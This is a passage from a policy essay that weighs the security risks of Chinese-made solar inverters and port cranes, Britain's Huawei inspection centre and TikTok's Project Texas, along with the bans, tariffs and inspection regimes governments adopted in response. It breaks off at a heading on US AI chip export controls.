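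One of the sources described the devices as "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid". The published facts don't support a claim that strong. The story did not report whether the radios were switched on, what they could control or whether anyone had ever used them. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" in his blog post *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025).

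An undocumented radio may also have an innocent explanation. A manufacturer may use the same circuit board in several products and leave a feature out of a model's manual because it is switched off in that model. The US Energy Department told Reuters that manufacturers often had trouble disclosing and documenting what their products could do, and that undocumented functions might not be malicious, but that buyers still needed to know about them. In that response, the department neither confirmed nor denied the discovery.

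Investigators in Denmark found undocumented components in imported energy equipment, but in early June the trade group Green Power Denmark ruled out a link with the American reports and said the case did not involve solar equipment. The discovery had briefly seemed to corroborate the story, and SolarPower Europe had called for strict cybersecurity rules.

### Why Deye's inverters stopped working

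A dispute over distribution rights provides much better evidence that a Chinese manufacturer can disable inverters after selling them. In November 2024, some owners in the United States and Puerto Rico found that their inverters had stopped working and were displaying a message to contact their dealer. Deye, the Chinese company that made them, also supplies the hardware and software for inverters that the US company Sol-Ark sells under its own brand.

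According to a consumer-rights wiki run by the repair business Rossmann Group, Deye had given a US distributor exclusive rights and disabled inverters it thought other sellers had imported unofficially. Anyone can edit a wiki, but EG4 Electronics (2024), which sells competing inverters, also noted that the messages on the inverters' screens referred to exclusivity agreements.

Deye gave a safety reason instead. It said its contracts forbid distributors from selling models in the United States that aren't certified to US safety standards, according to heise online's *Photovoltaics*. Its inverters regularly check whether they are authorized, and automatically display a warning if the check fails. Deye denied controlling the inverters remotely and said only a few had shown the message. Both explanations could be true, since an unofficial import may lack US certification and also undercut the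 official distributor. Sol-Ark said it had no control over what Deye did, and offered affected owners equivalent inverters at a discount.

The German technology blog BornCity reported in *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* that inverters without an internet connection kept working, which is hard to reconcile with Deye's denial. If the check had run entirely inside the device, those inverters should have stopped too. More likely, the inverters checked with a Deye server or received an instruction from one. Even if no employee triggered the shutdown that day, Deye had built a shutdown function that worked over the internet in other people's homes. Deye also said the problem was confined to the United States, but BornCity reported cases in Britain and Pakistan.

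The case resembles John Deere's remote lock, a commercial feature that someone could use for other purposes. None of these accounts connects the Chinese government to the shutdown, so we can learn little about the government from it. Evidently, far too few inverters were shut down to disrupt a grid. But the case shows that Deye, a large manufacturer, could shut down its inverters remotely without a hidden radio.

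### The Energy Department's inspection

After the Reuters story, the Energy Department had its national laboratories examine about 30 Chinese-made inverters. The department shared the resulting report, dated 20 January 2026, with parts of the energy industry but did not publish it. Nichola Groom of Reuters saw a copy and reported in February that it found "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality in inverters examined". Two inverters differed from their official documentation, and the department judged the differences harmless and unintentional.

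These two mismatches lend some support to the narrower part of the Reuters story, because they mean that Chinese inverters sometimes communicate in ways their documents omit. They also support the more mundane explanation that documentation often covers only the communication features that are switched on. The department noted this, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices*, whose reporter also saw the report. Neither news account covers the batteries in which Reuters' source said cellular radios were found.

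A sample of 30 can rule out a common problem but not a rare one. Suppose the laboratories picked the inverters at random and their tests always detected a hidden malicious radio. If one in ten inverters in use had such a radio, the laboratories would have had about a 4% chance of finding none (0.9^30). If one in a hundred did, that chance would have been about 74%. The real odds are harder to estimate because neither account gives the brands or explains how the laboratories chose the inverters. A supplier working with an intelligence agency might also modify only the units going to particular sites.

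More importantly, the published finding covers only wireless functions. It is a good reason to doubt that hidden radios are widespread, but it does not address malicious firmware or misuse of the inverters' ordinary connection to the manufacturer's cloud. Deye's inverters were probably shut down through that connection. The department warned that any device able to communicate carries a risk of remote access. It thought that tampering with a single inverter was unlikely to affect the whole grid, and that manipulating many sites in coordination could do more damage but would be harder.

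### The July listing

On 28 July 2026, six months after the department finished its report, the FCC added foreign-produced inverters to the Covered List. According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters to the Covered List*, the entry applied to devices that convert direct current to alternating current, or the reverse, and contain parts that let someone monitor, control or communicate with them remotely, for instance over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. It covered small inverters attached to single panels as well as the large central units at solar farms.

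As with routers, the ban covered only new models, not those already approved or installed, according to the FCC's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It did not affect purchases by federal agencies either. The FCC told the lawyer Keith Martin that approvals for existing models do not expire (*Foreign Inverter Ban*, 2026). The accompanying waiver allows software and firmware updates until 1 January 2029, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026). Chinese manufacturers therefore keep their existing remote access.

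The listing is based on a determination by the same kind of interagency body that had dealt with routers. The body cited dependence on foreign supply and the risk of cyberattack. In the passage quoted by the FCC (2026), it argued that remote connectivity "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters", collect data or help foreign governments with surveillance. It also warned that foreign manufacturers might damage equipment or cause an outage by pushing extra power onto the grid.

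The FCC's notice did not mention the Energy Department's inspection, and PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* quickly pointed out the contrast between the two. When reporters asked for specifics, an FCC official referred them to the published determinations and said the remote connections built into many of the devices create inherent vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *FCC blocks approval of new foreign-made robots, power inverters* (2026).

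This argument is compatible with the inspection, and it is stronger than the one about hidden radios because manufacturers advertise the remote connections and the Deye case shows what they make possible. But it does not explain the choice of remedy. Enphase's inverters have remote connections too. An inverter counts as foreign if it fails the Buy American test, which requires a domestic share of 65%, rising to 75% in 2029. On a plain reading, the test does not depend on who writes the firmware or runs the cloud server. An inverter from Fronius needs special permission, while one built in Texas from mostly American parts does not, even if engineers in China maintain its software.

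### What changed in August

The Defense Department sent a second determination on 19 August to the FCC, which rewrote the entry the next day. The new definition is narrower in one respect and broader in another.

It is narrower because it covers only inverters designed to run in parallel with the public grid, as defined in UL 1741, a US safety standard. The department reasoned that trouble with an off-grid inverter stays local. Excluding off-grid inverters makes sense if the purpose is to protect the grid, but it does nothing for households that depend on them. Judging by EG4's statement, off-grid users were among those most worried by the Deye shutdown.

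The broader definition now includes wired connections such as Ethernet. In early August the FCC had been unable to tell Martin whether they counted. The Defense Department said that the original wording had always included them, but it added them explicitly "for the avoidance of doubt". Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCC Modifies Covered List Entry for Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) explains that the definition also covers an inverter designed to take a communications part that the manufacturer has not yet installed. Manufacturers can therefore no longer easily avoid the ban by shipping inverters without their radios.

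Under the third change, inverters that qualify for the tax credit in Section 45X of the US tax code no longer count as foreign, even if they have less than 65% domestic content. The credit rewards companies for making certain energy components in the United States. The FCC (2026) quoted the Defense Department's argument that Congress and the president had already decided to treat such inverters as domestic. That is an odd basis for a security finding, although the credit does restrict help from "prohibited foreign entities", a category aimed largely at companies tied to China. An inverter assembled in Ohio from German and Japanese parts could benefit from the change, and it is hard to see what risk the July version reduced by excluding it.

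### Supply and cost

US-based companies supplied only 7% of the inverters shipped in the United States in 2020, according to the July determination. The interagency body considered this dependence itself a danger, since a supply interruption could threaten the country's electricity. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, in a statement the FCC circulated, agreed that relying on a foreign adversary for such technology made no sense. Martin found it ironic that the government wanted to prevent a supply disruption by banning most of the suppliers.

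Investors were fairly relaxed at first. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen told St. John that clients regarded the listing as "kind of a non-event" because approved models could stay on sale. Julien Dumoulin-Smith of the investment firm Jefferies also saw little immediate effect but thought the restrictions could gradually shift market share. The restrictions matter because wind, solar and batteries made up about 92% of the generating capacity the United States added in 2025.

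The US could manage without some types of Chinese inverters more easily than others. Joe Shangraw, an inverter analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, thought home solar was in a good position and battery projects were fairly well supplied by Tesla and other companies with US factories. He was less sure about large solar farms. GE Vernova has opened an inverter factory in Pittsburgh and could expand it, and Spanish and German manufacturers might get conditional approval. But if the government set a hard deadline and stopped all new imports, Shangraw said, "we'd be in trouble". None of the analysts St. John quoted estimated the extra cost, so the claim that the ban will make solar power much more expensive is still a guess.

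The timing depends on when today's models become obsolete. Shangraw pointed out that new federal cybersecurity or grid performance requirements could make that happen sooner, because a significant redesign may need new FCC approval. The waiver for updates does not cover hardware, so a foreign manufacturer that wanted to add a more secure chip might have to apply for conditional approval while its older, less secure model stayed on sale.

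### Restrictions in Europe

Lithuania restricted remote access to Chinese equipment rather than its sale. In November 2024 its parliament passed a law barring suppliers from countries it regards as a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery plants above 100 kilowatts. The law took effect for new plants in May 2025 and gave existing ones another year. Owners can keep their Chinese inverters, but they need someone other than the Chinese supplier to handle remote maintenance and updates.

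This measure deals more directly with a remote shutdown than the American ban does, and it covers equipment already in use. But the new maintenance company may still install firmware that a Chinese manufacturer wrote, and the threshold leaves out home systems, which DNV considers less secure than large plants. The measure also doesn't keep out intruders unconnected to the supplier. Uri Sadot, who leads SolarPower Europe's work on digitalisation, has cited an attack on 22 customers of the Lithuanian energy company Ignitis as one of the few real attacks on solar equipment (PV Tech's *Solar cybersecurity goes 'mainstream'*).

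SolarPower Europe's study recommended something similar for the whole European Union. It would bar companies outside the EU from controlling more than a critical amount of capacity, directly or through updates, unless they were based in a "secure" jurisdiction. DNV suggested defining "secure" by the list of countries whose data protection the EU considers adequate, which includes the United States but not China.

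As a first step, the European Commission in April 2026 barred inverters made by "high-risk" suppliers, including every manufacturer headquartered in China, from solar and storage projects that receive EU funding or loans from EU institutions. Investors and the renewable energy industry asked for more time, but the Commission kept its deadline of 1 November, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). Projects without EU money can still use Chinese inverters.

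Wood Mackenzie expects the rule to affect more than 21 GW of demand between 2027 and 2030 and to reduce solar and storage installations across the EU by 3% in that period (*EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment*, 2026). Installations in central and eastern Europe are forecast to fall by at least 5%, because projects there rely more on EU money and on cheap Chinese equipment (Energy Global's *EU inverter restrictions could cut forecast CEE solar and storage installations*). Developers there reported that other manufacturers' products were not readily available locally, although Wood Mackenzie estimates that in about a year these manufacturers will be able to supply Europe with more than 150 GW, which exceeds demand.

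The Commission is also considering wider restrictions. In October an expert group advising it recommended limits on high-risk suppliers' components and software in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in systems (*EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026)). A September draft might replace the country-based test with a company-based one, according to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). That would give a Chinese manufacturer some chance of staying in the market. It would also require officials to explain what is wrong with a particular supplier instead of just citing its home country.

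## Port cranes: dependence on one Chinese maker

Ship-to-shore cranes move containers between a ship and the quay. Nearly 80% of those at US ports came from Shanghai Zhenhua Heavy Industries (ZPMC), a Chinese state-owned company, according to a House investigation covered in *House Committee Warns of Chinese Cranes Threat to U.S. Port Security* (Schuler, 2024). Ports have far less choice of supplier than buyers of solar inverters, who can choose among more than a dozen large manufacturers.

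The crane is a steel frame on rails along the quay, with a boom that reaches out over the ship. A trolley runs along the boom and carries a spreader, a frame that locks onto a container's corners. The operator lifts the container, brings the trolley back over the quay and lowers the load onto a truck or trailer. Computers are involved in almost every step. A programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer, turns the operator's joystick movements into commands for the electric motors, reduces the load's swing and keeps the crane within its limits. A separate computer usually records faults and running hours for the maintenance staff. Many cranes also have cameras that read container numbers, and at some terminals the operator works the crane from an office over a network.

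Someone who could rewrite the controller's program could stop the crane or, with more skill, make it unsafe. With access to only the maintenance computer, they would learn little beyond how hard the crane was working, unless the port or the manufacturer had poorly separated that computer from the controller.

American companies pioneered container cranes in the 1950s but had largely stopped building them by the mid-1990s. ZPMC started in 1992, as China's ports began to expand, which gave it a huge home market. It undercut its Western and Japanese rivals and delivered its cranes fully assembled on its own ships, so ports could use them soon after they arrived.

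### The 2024 House investigation

On 12 September 2024, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published a 51-page, Republican-led report on the cranes. Investigators had reviewed contracts between ZPMC and US ports and questioned suppliers such as ABB, a Swiss company whose control systems go into many cranes.

The finding that drew the most attention concerned cellular modems that the ports had not requested and that were not in their contracts. Matishak notes in *Chinese-made port cranes in US included 'backdoor' modems, House report says* that the modems were connected to Linux computers on the cranes and that port technicians understood them to be for diagnostics. The committees did not specify exactly what the modems were. In March of that year, The Wall Street Journal had reported that investigators knew of more than a dozen on cranes at one port and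 another in a server room at a second port.

The committees also found that ZPMC, a Chinese state company, had repeatedly asked ports for remote access to its cranes, particularly on the West Coast. Many contracts let other suppliers send critical internal components to ZPMC for installation in China, so even Western controls could pass through its yard before reaching a port. Most did not forbid ZPMC from making unauthorised changes.

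The committees wanted the Department of Homeland Security to tell ports to cut any connection between the cranes and ZPMC, including the modems, and install software that monitors the cranes' control systems. They wanted priority for the port of Guam, which the US military would rely on in a war over Taiwan.

These findings rest on documents and port staff's accounts, but the committees' larger conclusions are inferences. The committees called the modems a "significant backdoor security vulnerability" that could bypass firewalls and potentially disrupt port operations. They are right about firewalls, which any cellular modem could bypass. Whether these modems could disrupt operations depends on whether the Linux computers could send commands to the crane's controller or only read from it, which the published findings don't establish. The committees themselves wrote that the modems were meant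 to collect usage data, which any manufacturer that sells maintenance would want. The modems weren't entirely hidden, since the technicians knew about them, but the ports had never agreed to them.

ZPMC's requests for access to its cranes are also ambiguous. The company wanted access, and Chinese law could oblige it to share that access with the state. But if it already had secret control of the cranes, it would have had less reason to ask.

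The installation work in China is harder to dismiss, because a port cannot undo it by unplugging something. It gave ZPMC an opportunity to tamper with the controls, but the committees did not identify a component that it had altered. They described a capability, writing that ZPMC "could, if desired, serve as a Trojan horse" for the Chinese state.

ZPMC told investors in March 2024, after the first news reports about the modems, that its cranes posed no cybersecurity risk to any port. A year earlier, the American Association of Port Authorities (AAPA), the ports' trade association, had said that it knew of no security breach caused by a crane at a US port, and that even modern cranes cannot track the origin, destination or nature of the cargo. The AAPA is not neutral, because its members own the cranes and would have to pay for new ones, but no case on the public record contradicts it.

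The most suspicious incident was in 2021, when, according to the Wall Street Journal, the FBI found intelligence-gathering equipment on a ship delivering ZPMC cranes to Baltimore. Because the equipment was on the ship, it is weak evidence about the cranes. Rear Admiral John Vann, then head of the Coast Guard's cyber command, told Congress in February 2024 that his teams had found "openings" in Chinese-made cranes that were there by design. That description would fit an ordinary remote maintenance feature as well as a malicious one.

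### The Coast Guard's orders

On 21 February 2024, before the committees finished their work, President Biden signed an executive order on port security (Long 2024, *Biden to set cybersecurity standards for nation's ports*, Associated Press). The order let the Coast Guard require ports to fix weaknesses in their computer systems, and it obliged ports to report cyberattacks. The Coast Guard also issued a security directive to the owners and operators of the more than 200 Chinese-made cranes at US ports, and followed it with a second directive that November.

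The Coast Guard considers the text of both directives sensitive and shows it only to people who have to comply, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the directives are. It has publicly described them as requirements for managing cyber risk.

A more general Coast Guard rule took effect on 16 July 2025 and applies regardless of who made the equipment. Ports and US-flagged ships must appoint a cybersecurity officer, assess their systems and submit a security plan by 16 July 2027, according to MarineLink's *As USCG Cyber Rules Loom, Assessing Security Risks of Crew Connectivity* (2026). The current warning from the US Maritime Administration (MARAD), *2026-007-Worldwide-Worldwide-Foreign Adversarial Technological, Physical, and Cyber Influence* (2026), replaces a 2025 advisory. A February 2024 version singled out Chinese-made cranes.

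None of these measures stops a terminal from using the ZPMC cranes it has or from ordering more.

### A 100% duty that lasted one day

The government has used tariffs to influence what ports buy next. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a 25% tariff on Chinese cranes. Because buying a crane can take more than two years, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) exempted cranes that ports had ordered before 14 May 2024, as long as they arrived by 14 May 2026, according to WorldCargo News' *USTR exempts STS crane orders arriving by May, 2026 from 25% tariff*. AAPA's *ports applaud limited exemption oppose broad crane tariffs* estimates that the exemption would save ports more than $130 million.

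The Trump administration went further in October 2025 by imposing an additional duty of 100%. USTR's *Notice of Modification and Proposed Modification of Section 301 Action* (2025) applied it to cranes made in China, cranes made anywhere by a Chinese-controlled company, and cranes built elsewhere with Chinese components. The duty could therefore have applied to a Finnish manufacturer's cranes if they contained Chinese steelwork. Cranes under contract before 17 April 2025 were exempt if they reached the United States within about two years.

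Some companies and trade groups had asked USTR to treat cranes with Chinese information technology differently from cranes without it. USTR refused to separate the electronics from what it called the "unfairly priced steel superstructure". The duty therefore gave ports no reason to order a Chinese-built crane with controls supplied and installed by someone else, even though such a crane would remove much of the worry about remote access. USTR also rejected requests for a delay, saying that depending on China for cranes carried national and economic security risks.

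The duty took effect on 9 November 2025. The next day USTR suspended it for a year, along with fees on Chinese ships, under a trade deal between President Trump and President Xi. USTR's *Notice of Modification of Section 301 Action* (2025) said the measures were "no longer appropriate" given the deal and China's commitment to negotiate. USTR had said in October that the duty was also meant to give it leverage over China, and it used the duty that way. But the security risk that had been too serious for a delay in October was the same in November. As with TikTok, the government treated a security measure as negotiable in trade talks.

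In November 2026 USTR extended the suspension through 9 January 2027 (Schuler 2026, *U.S. Formalizes Two-Month Extension of China Ship Port Fee Suspension*). Some commenters on the extension wanted USTR to consider the crane duties separately from the ship fees.

A port that imports a Chinese crane in December 2026 therefore does not pay the 100% duty, though that duty could return on 10 January. The 25% tariff comes from a separate trade case that the truce does not cover. Under the terms published in 2024, its exemption for older orders ended in May 2026. The Supreme Court struck down the president's country-specific emergency tariffs in February 2026, and on 25 November the administration proposed new ones on China and 13 other economies under a different law, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Proposes New Tariffs on China, EU and SE Asia*. A port that orders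 a crane now can't know what duty it will owe when the crane arrives.

### Why nobody ordered the cranes removed

The AAPA estimated that a 25% tariff would have added $130 million to the cost of the around 35 cranes on order, which implies they were worth about $520 million, or $15 million each. At that price, 200 replacements would cost about $3 billion, excluding removal of the old cranes and the higher prices that ZPMC's competitors usually charge. That is less than the $4.98 billion estimate for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment in small carriers' networks, so cost alone would not have ruled out replacing the cranes.

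Supply is the bigger obstacle. *STS 2025 order book & trends* (Van der Poel, 2026) covers 197 cranes delivered to deep-sea container ports worldwide in 2025. ZPMC made almost 70% of them, and two other Chinese manufacturers, HHMC and Sany, brought the Chinese share above 80%. All other manufacturers together delivered fewer than 40. At that rate, they would need about five years to replace 200 cranes at US ports, even if they sold to nobody else. Actual output is probably somewhat higher, because the count relies on news reports and terminal operators' websites. But ports elsewhere would also be competing for those cranes.

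American crane production was still only a plan when the House committees issued their report. According to Matishak, Rob Silvers, a senior homeland security official, said that week that the government was working with the Japanese company Mitsui to build cranes in the United States "for the first time in decades".

Cranes are also expected to last 15 to 20 years, so a port that bought ZPMC cranes in 2022 could still be using them in 2040. Only 18 of the 197 deliveries were replacements, fewer than that lifespan would imply. Van der Poel suggests that ports may be overhauling old cranes to postpone buying new ones, or that replacements get less publicity.

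Disconnecting a modem, by contrast, is a job for one technician. If it cost $10,000 a crane, including a search for other connections, doing it at every Chinese-made crane in the country would cost about $2 million, less than a thousandth of the price of replacing them. The cranes would lose remote diagnostics, so some repairs would take longer. They would also keep whatever software ZPMC had installed, so disconnection would remove less of the risk than replacement. Still, it would deal with the modems investigators found, and even the House committees recommended disconnection rather than removal.

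### Parts and service

A port can disconnect every modem on its cranes and still depend on ZPMC to keep them running. Cranes work outdoors in salt air, often around the clock, and their wheels, brakes, gearboxes and spreaders wear out. The port needs replacements that fit, and sometimes engineers who know the design. ZPMC could refuse to supply either, or Beijing could forbid it to. Neither would require a hidden radio or malicious code, so inspecting the crane would not reveal the risk.

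Governments and companies have used this kind of power openly, as John Deere did in Russia and the United States did against ZTE. China did something similar in 2025, when its export controls on rare earth magnets forced some foreign carmakers to pause production. ZPMC is not publicly known to have withheld parts from a US port.

Withholding parts would disable cranes much more slowly than a shutdown command, because each crane would keep running until something important broke. Ports hold spares, can strip one crane to repair another, and can pay a local machine shop to copy a wheel or a bracket. They can also often buy motor drives and controllers directly from manufacturers such as ABB. ZPMC therefore probably has the least control over the supply of electronics, which worry security officials most, and more over the supply of heavy mechanical parts built to its own designs.

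That makes USTR's refusal to distinguish between electronics and steel easier to defend. Trusted controls would reduce the danger of remote access, but a port whose crane has a ZPMC frame would still depend on ZPMC. The duty would have applied to finished cranes, so ports could have kept buying spare parts for cranes they already owned.

ZPMC has the most power over ports that want to grow. Most of the cranes delivered in 2025 added capacity rather than replacing old machines. If China stopped selling cranes to the United States, the existing ones would keep unloading ships, but a port planning a new terminal might wait years before another manufacturer could take its order.

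## Inspection and local control as alternatives to a ban

A buyer can keep equipment from a supplier it distrusts but unplug the modems, as the House committees advised for cranes. It can also inspect the product's hardware and code, or put a trusted local company in charge of its data and updates. A government can approve products one by one. Britain inspected Huawei's equipment for a decade but still banned new Huawei 5G equipment. TikTok spent heavily on local control, and the United States still forced its sale. Neither government acted simply because the safeguards had failed.

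### The evaluation centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed the technical work and chose which products to examine. The staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, and Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. From 2014, an oversight board reported on the centre annually. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

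The arrangement gave Britain unusually good access, even though the inspectors were employed by Huawei, the company under suspicion. Huawei supplied source code, and the centre had room to build replicas of the operators' networks. In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. It normally told Huawei at the same time so that the company could fix them, but it could withhold details of a flaw serious enough to threaten the country, and did so in 2019.

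Much of what the evaluation centre found was poor engineering. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes base station software with 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. Huawei cut this to six copies in a later release, which still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. In places, programmers had redefined a command labelled "safe" so that it ran the unsafe version. The oversight board thought some programmers might be hiding bad code instead of fixing it.

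The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects, but the board noted that a range of attackers could exploit such flaws.

### Matching the code to the installed software

A program called a compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a binary, the file that a device runs. Inspectors who have read the source code still need to know that the binary in the network came from it. They can check by compiling the source code themselves and comparing the result with the binary the supplier shipped. The two files need not be identical, but the inspectors must be able to explain any differences.

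Huawei's products mostly failed this test at first. The *Annual Report 2018* records that headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of the source code, and that the replacement packages all contained more. Huawei then analysed four products from different parts of the company and found that the problem of unrepeatable builds extended across its product lines. After much work, engineers rebuilt one product reliably, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software their networks didn't have. The board said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks.

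The cause seems to have been disorder rather than concealment. Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier jobs as well as outdated tools, some of which could produce different binaries from the same source code. Still, eight years after the centre opened, the inspectors could not be confident that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

The centre had matched eight builds by the time of the *Annual Report 2020*. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was treating each match as a special project rather than a normal product of its engineering. The *Annual Report 2021* again counted eight builds, and recorded Huawei's promise to provide matching code for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The public cannot tell whether Huawei kept that promise because, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns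 raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, the government has published no further annual reports.

Even a perfect match proves only that the inspectors examined the right code, not that the code is well written or secure.

### Why a clean inspection says little about the next update

An inspection applies to one version of a product, and an update replaces that version. Huawei's patches often changed a significant part of the software. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of the same 5G base station for four operators. It aimed to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years. If a product were evaluated every two years and updated every three months, an operator would install about seven uninspected versions between evaluations.

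An update can make a product worse even if the vendor has no bad intent. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in code that handled traffic from users in Huawei's broadband equipment. In fixing them, Huawei introduced another major problem, and the NCSC made it rewrite the code. By the time the centre examined the new code in 2020, Huawei had fixed all the flaws.

When a patch is urgent, operators must either stay exposed or install unchecked code, the same choice Senator Markey described in TikTok's case. Inspectors can save time by checking only what has changed, provided they can match both the old and new versions to their source code.

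The oversight board wrote in 2019 that a single "good" build would provide no confidence in a product's long-term security. It wanted sustained improvement across several versions and products. Such a record would be good evidence that Huawei's engineers had become competent. It would be weaker evidence about how the company would respond to an order from Beijing, because a supplier could ship clean code for years before receiving one.

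### Why Britain excluded Huawei anyway

In January 2020, after two years of critical reports, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still thought it could manage the risk from Huawei equipment at the edge of the network. It changed its advice because of the US sanctions announced that May. The centre that inspected Huawei's products was part of Huawei UK, which was on the Entity List, the US export blacklist. According to the NCSC, the new rules would have stopped Huawei from sending affected products, designs and binaries to the inspection centre.

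The two sides solved that problem in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company, which Huawei still owned indirectly but which was not on the list. They had no such solution for the products. Huawei could redesign them around other companies' processors or try to make chips without American technology, a task the NCSC called "truly Herculean". Either way, Huawei, which had a poor engineering record, would be redesigning complicated equipment in a hurry. If Huawei also built new chip-making tools, the centre would have to examine those too. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

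Britain thus had a real technical reason to stop buying the equipment, but a political decision in Washington had created that reason. Fortune (2020) attributed the British review to a hardening American stance and quoted an analyst who thought the pandemic had made dependence on Chinese suppliers look more dangerous. The NCSC expected the US to keep tightening the sanctions until they worked, so even a successful redesign might have run into new restrictions.

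The NCSC was willing to let operators keep buying Huawei's fibre broadband equipment for a transitional period, because Nokia was the only other established supplier and relying on one company seemed riskier. It also warned that quickly removing all Huawei equipment from British networks would be more dangerous than keeping it. The government's order to remove existing 5G equipment by the end of 2027 was slower and narrower than the removal the NCSC had warned against. But the order still went beyond the published technical analysis, under which operators could have kept that equipment with NCSC supervision, so this part of the decision looks mainly political.

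### Project Texas

Britain inspected code that Huawei wrote and telecom operators ran. TikTok's plan, Project Texas, would have combined inspection with giving an American company control over where the software ran and where the data went. In July 2022, TikTok set up a US subsidiary to handle the most sensitive work, including access to Americans' data and decisions on content. Lawfare describes a board that would report to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign deals for national security risks, instead of to ByteDance.

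Oracle would host the US app and its data, monitor the data entering and leaving the subsidiary, and inspect the source code, including the recommendation algorithm. The draft agreement also let the government order a temporary shutdown in certain cases, such as if TikTok ran unreviewed code. TikTok carried out much of the plan without waiting for approval. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) reported that the two companies had spent "billions of dollars" on it, and techyes' *Tiktok v garland creators brief first amendment*, a reposted article, gives a figure of $2 billion.

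US officials objected that some data would still go to China. The agreement protected most personal information but allowed TikTok to send ByteDance certain "excepted data", including encrypted phone numbers and email addresses. ByteDance would also keep writing the code, partly in China. The code had two billion lines, which officials put at about 40 times as many as Microsoft Windows has. They doubted that Oracle could review all of it, especially since ByteDance kept changing it (government declaration, quoted in Complete Music Update, 2024).

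TikTok replied that Oracle could use standard methods to speed up the work, and that no software company could pass a perfect review. This fairly answers the objection about the code's size, because checking changes takes much less work than reading everything from the beginning. It does not answer another government argument, that China could exert influence through TikTok's ordinary features even if Oracle verified every line. For example, TikTok staff can promote selected videos, which they call "heating", and they use the same code to promote a singer as they would to promote propaganda.

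The same limit applies to hardware. An inverter may have a legitimate remote shutdown function. An inspector can confirm that the function works as documented, but cannot tell from the code who might order the supplier to use it.

The Department of Justice (2024) argued that the power to shut TikTok down would not help much either, because the government could use it only after detecting a violation, which the department doubted the government could do. The department had accepted security agreements with other companies when compliance was easier to check, as with limits on who could enter a building.

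The D.C. Circuit (2024), the appeals court in Washington, upheld the law forcing a sale of TikTok in December 2024, before the case reached the Supreme Court. It accepted that TikTok's safeguards would reduce the risk to some extent. But it treated the adequacy of Oracle's review as a matter of judgment, and declined to overrule officials who had negotiated for two years and still did not trust ByteDance to comply. It did not find that the review had failed a technical test. The ruling is good evidence that a court will let the US government reject local control, but only weak evidence that such control cannot work.

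The US government rejected Project Texas partly because of its technical weaknesses and partly because ByteDance owned TikTok. The joint venture that now runs the US app still relies on Oracle's code review and an algorithm licensed from ByteDance.

### Inverters without radios

A simpler approach is to ship the hardware without the part that communicates. A Chinese manufacturer could leave an empty slot in an inverter, and a US installer could fit a radio from an approved company, which would also run the monitoring service. The owner would keep the app and remote diagnosis, but the manufacturer would lose its direct connection to the inverter.

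An engineer can check an inverter for a radio, network port or other means of communication more easily than they can check millions of lines of code. If it has none, its manufacturer cannot send it a command. The engineer has to open the inverter to be sure, because the product documents may be incomplete. They also have to check a sample of later deliveries, because the manufacturer could change the design.

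The manufacturer's firmware stays in the inverter, however, so a built-in timer could still switch the inverter off. The approved company might also pass on the manufacturer's updates unchecked, as Lithuania's new maintenance companies might. The company would also be able to send commands itself, so someone who broke into its servers might be able to shut down many inverters at once.

Separating the radio from the inverter would still make a sudden shutdown by a Chinese manufacturer much harder. But the FCC's August 2026 revision ruled out this approach for new foreign-made models that connect to the grid. It did so because of a legal definition, not because an approved radio had proved unsafe.

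Owners of inverters that are already installed can still replace the manufacturer's radio if the design allows it.

### Approving products one by one

Individual approval could in principle combine these methods. A government could require a supplier to provide source code that matches its binaries and have a local company hold the key that signs updates, so the supplier could not install an update alone. The local company would still have to judge code it had not written, but it could delay or refuse a suspicious update.

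In 2026, the FCC granted conditional approvals to router makers such as Netgear and Nokia without asking for security test results. Under its guidance, the FCC asked applicants for disclosures about ownership, components and updates, and for a plan to invest in US production.

These disclosures can reveal a hidden owner or a dependence on Chinese firmware. If the companies keep their promises about factories, they can reduce dependence on foreign supply. Neither the disclosures nor the promises show that a router is secure, because a company could meet every production target and still ship a badly flawed update.

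The first two router approvals, for Adtran and Netgear, will expire by mid-October 2027 unless the Defense Department renews them. The companies may issue many updates before then, but the progress reports they owe the government are about moving production to the United States.

The procedure gives companies from friendly countries a way back into the market. It is much less useful for making a distrusted supplier's product acceptable, because the router guidance did not describe a technical test that a Chinese manufacturer could pass to overcome objections to its ownership.

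## Location tracking and shutdown functions in exported US chips

In the AI chip trade, the United States is the supplier, and the foreign data centres that buy the chips have to trust it. Congress is close to requiring American companies to check where their chips are after export. Some researchers have gone further and proposed chips that would stop working without the supplier's continued approval.

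### Why the US restricts AI chips

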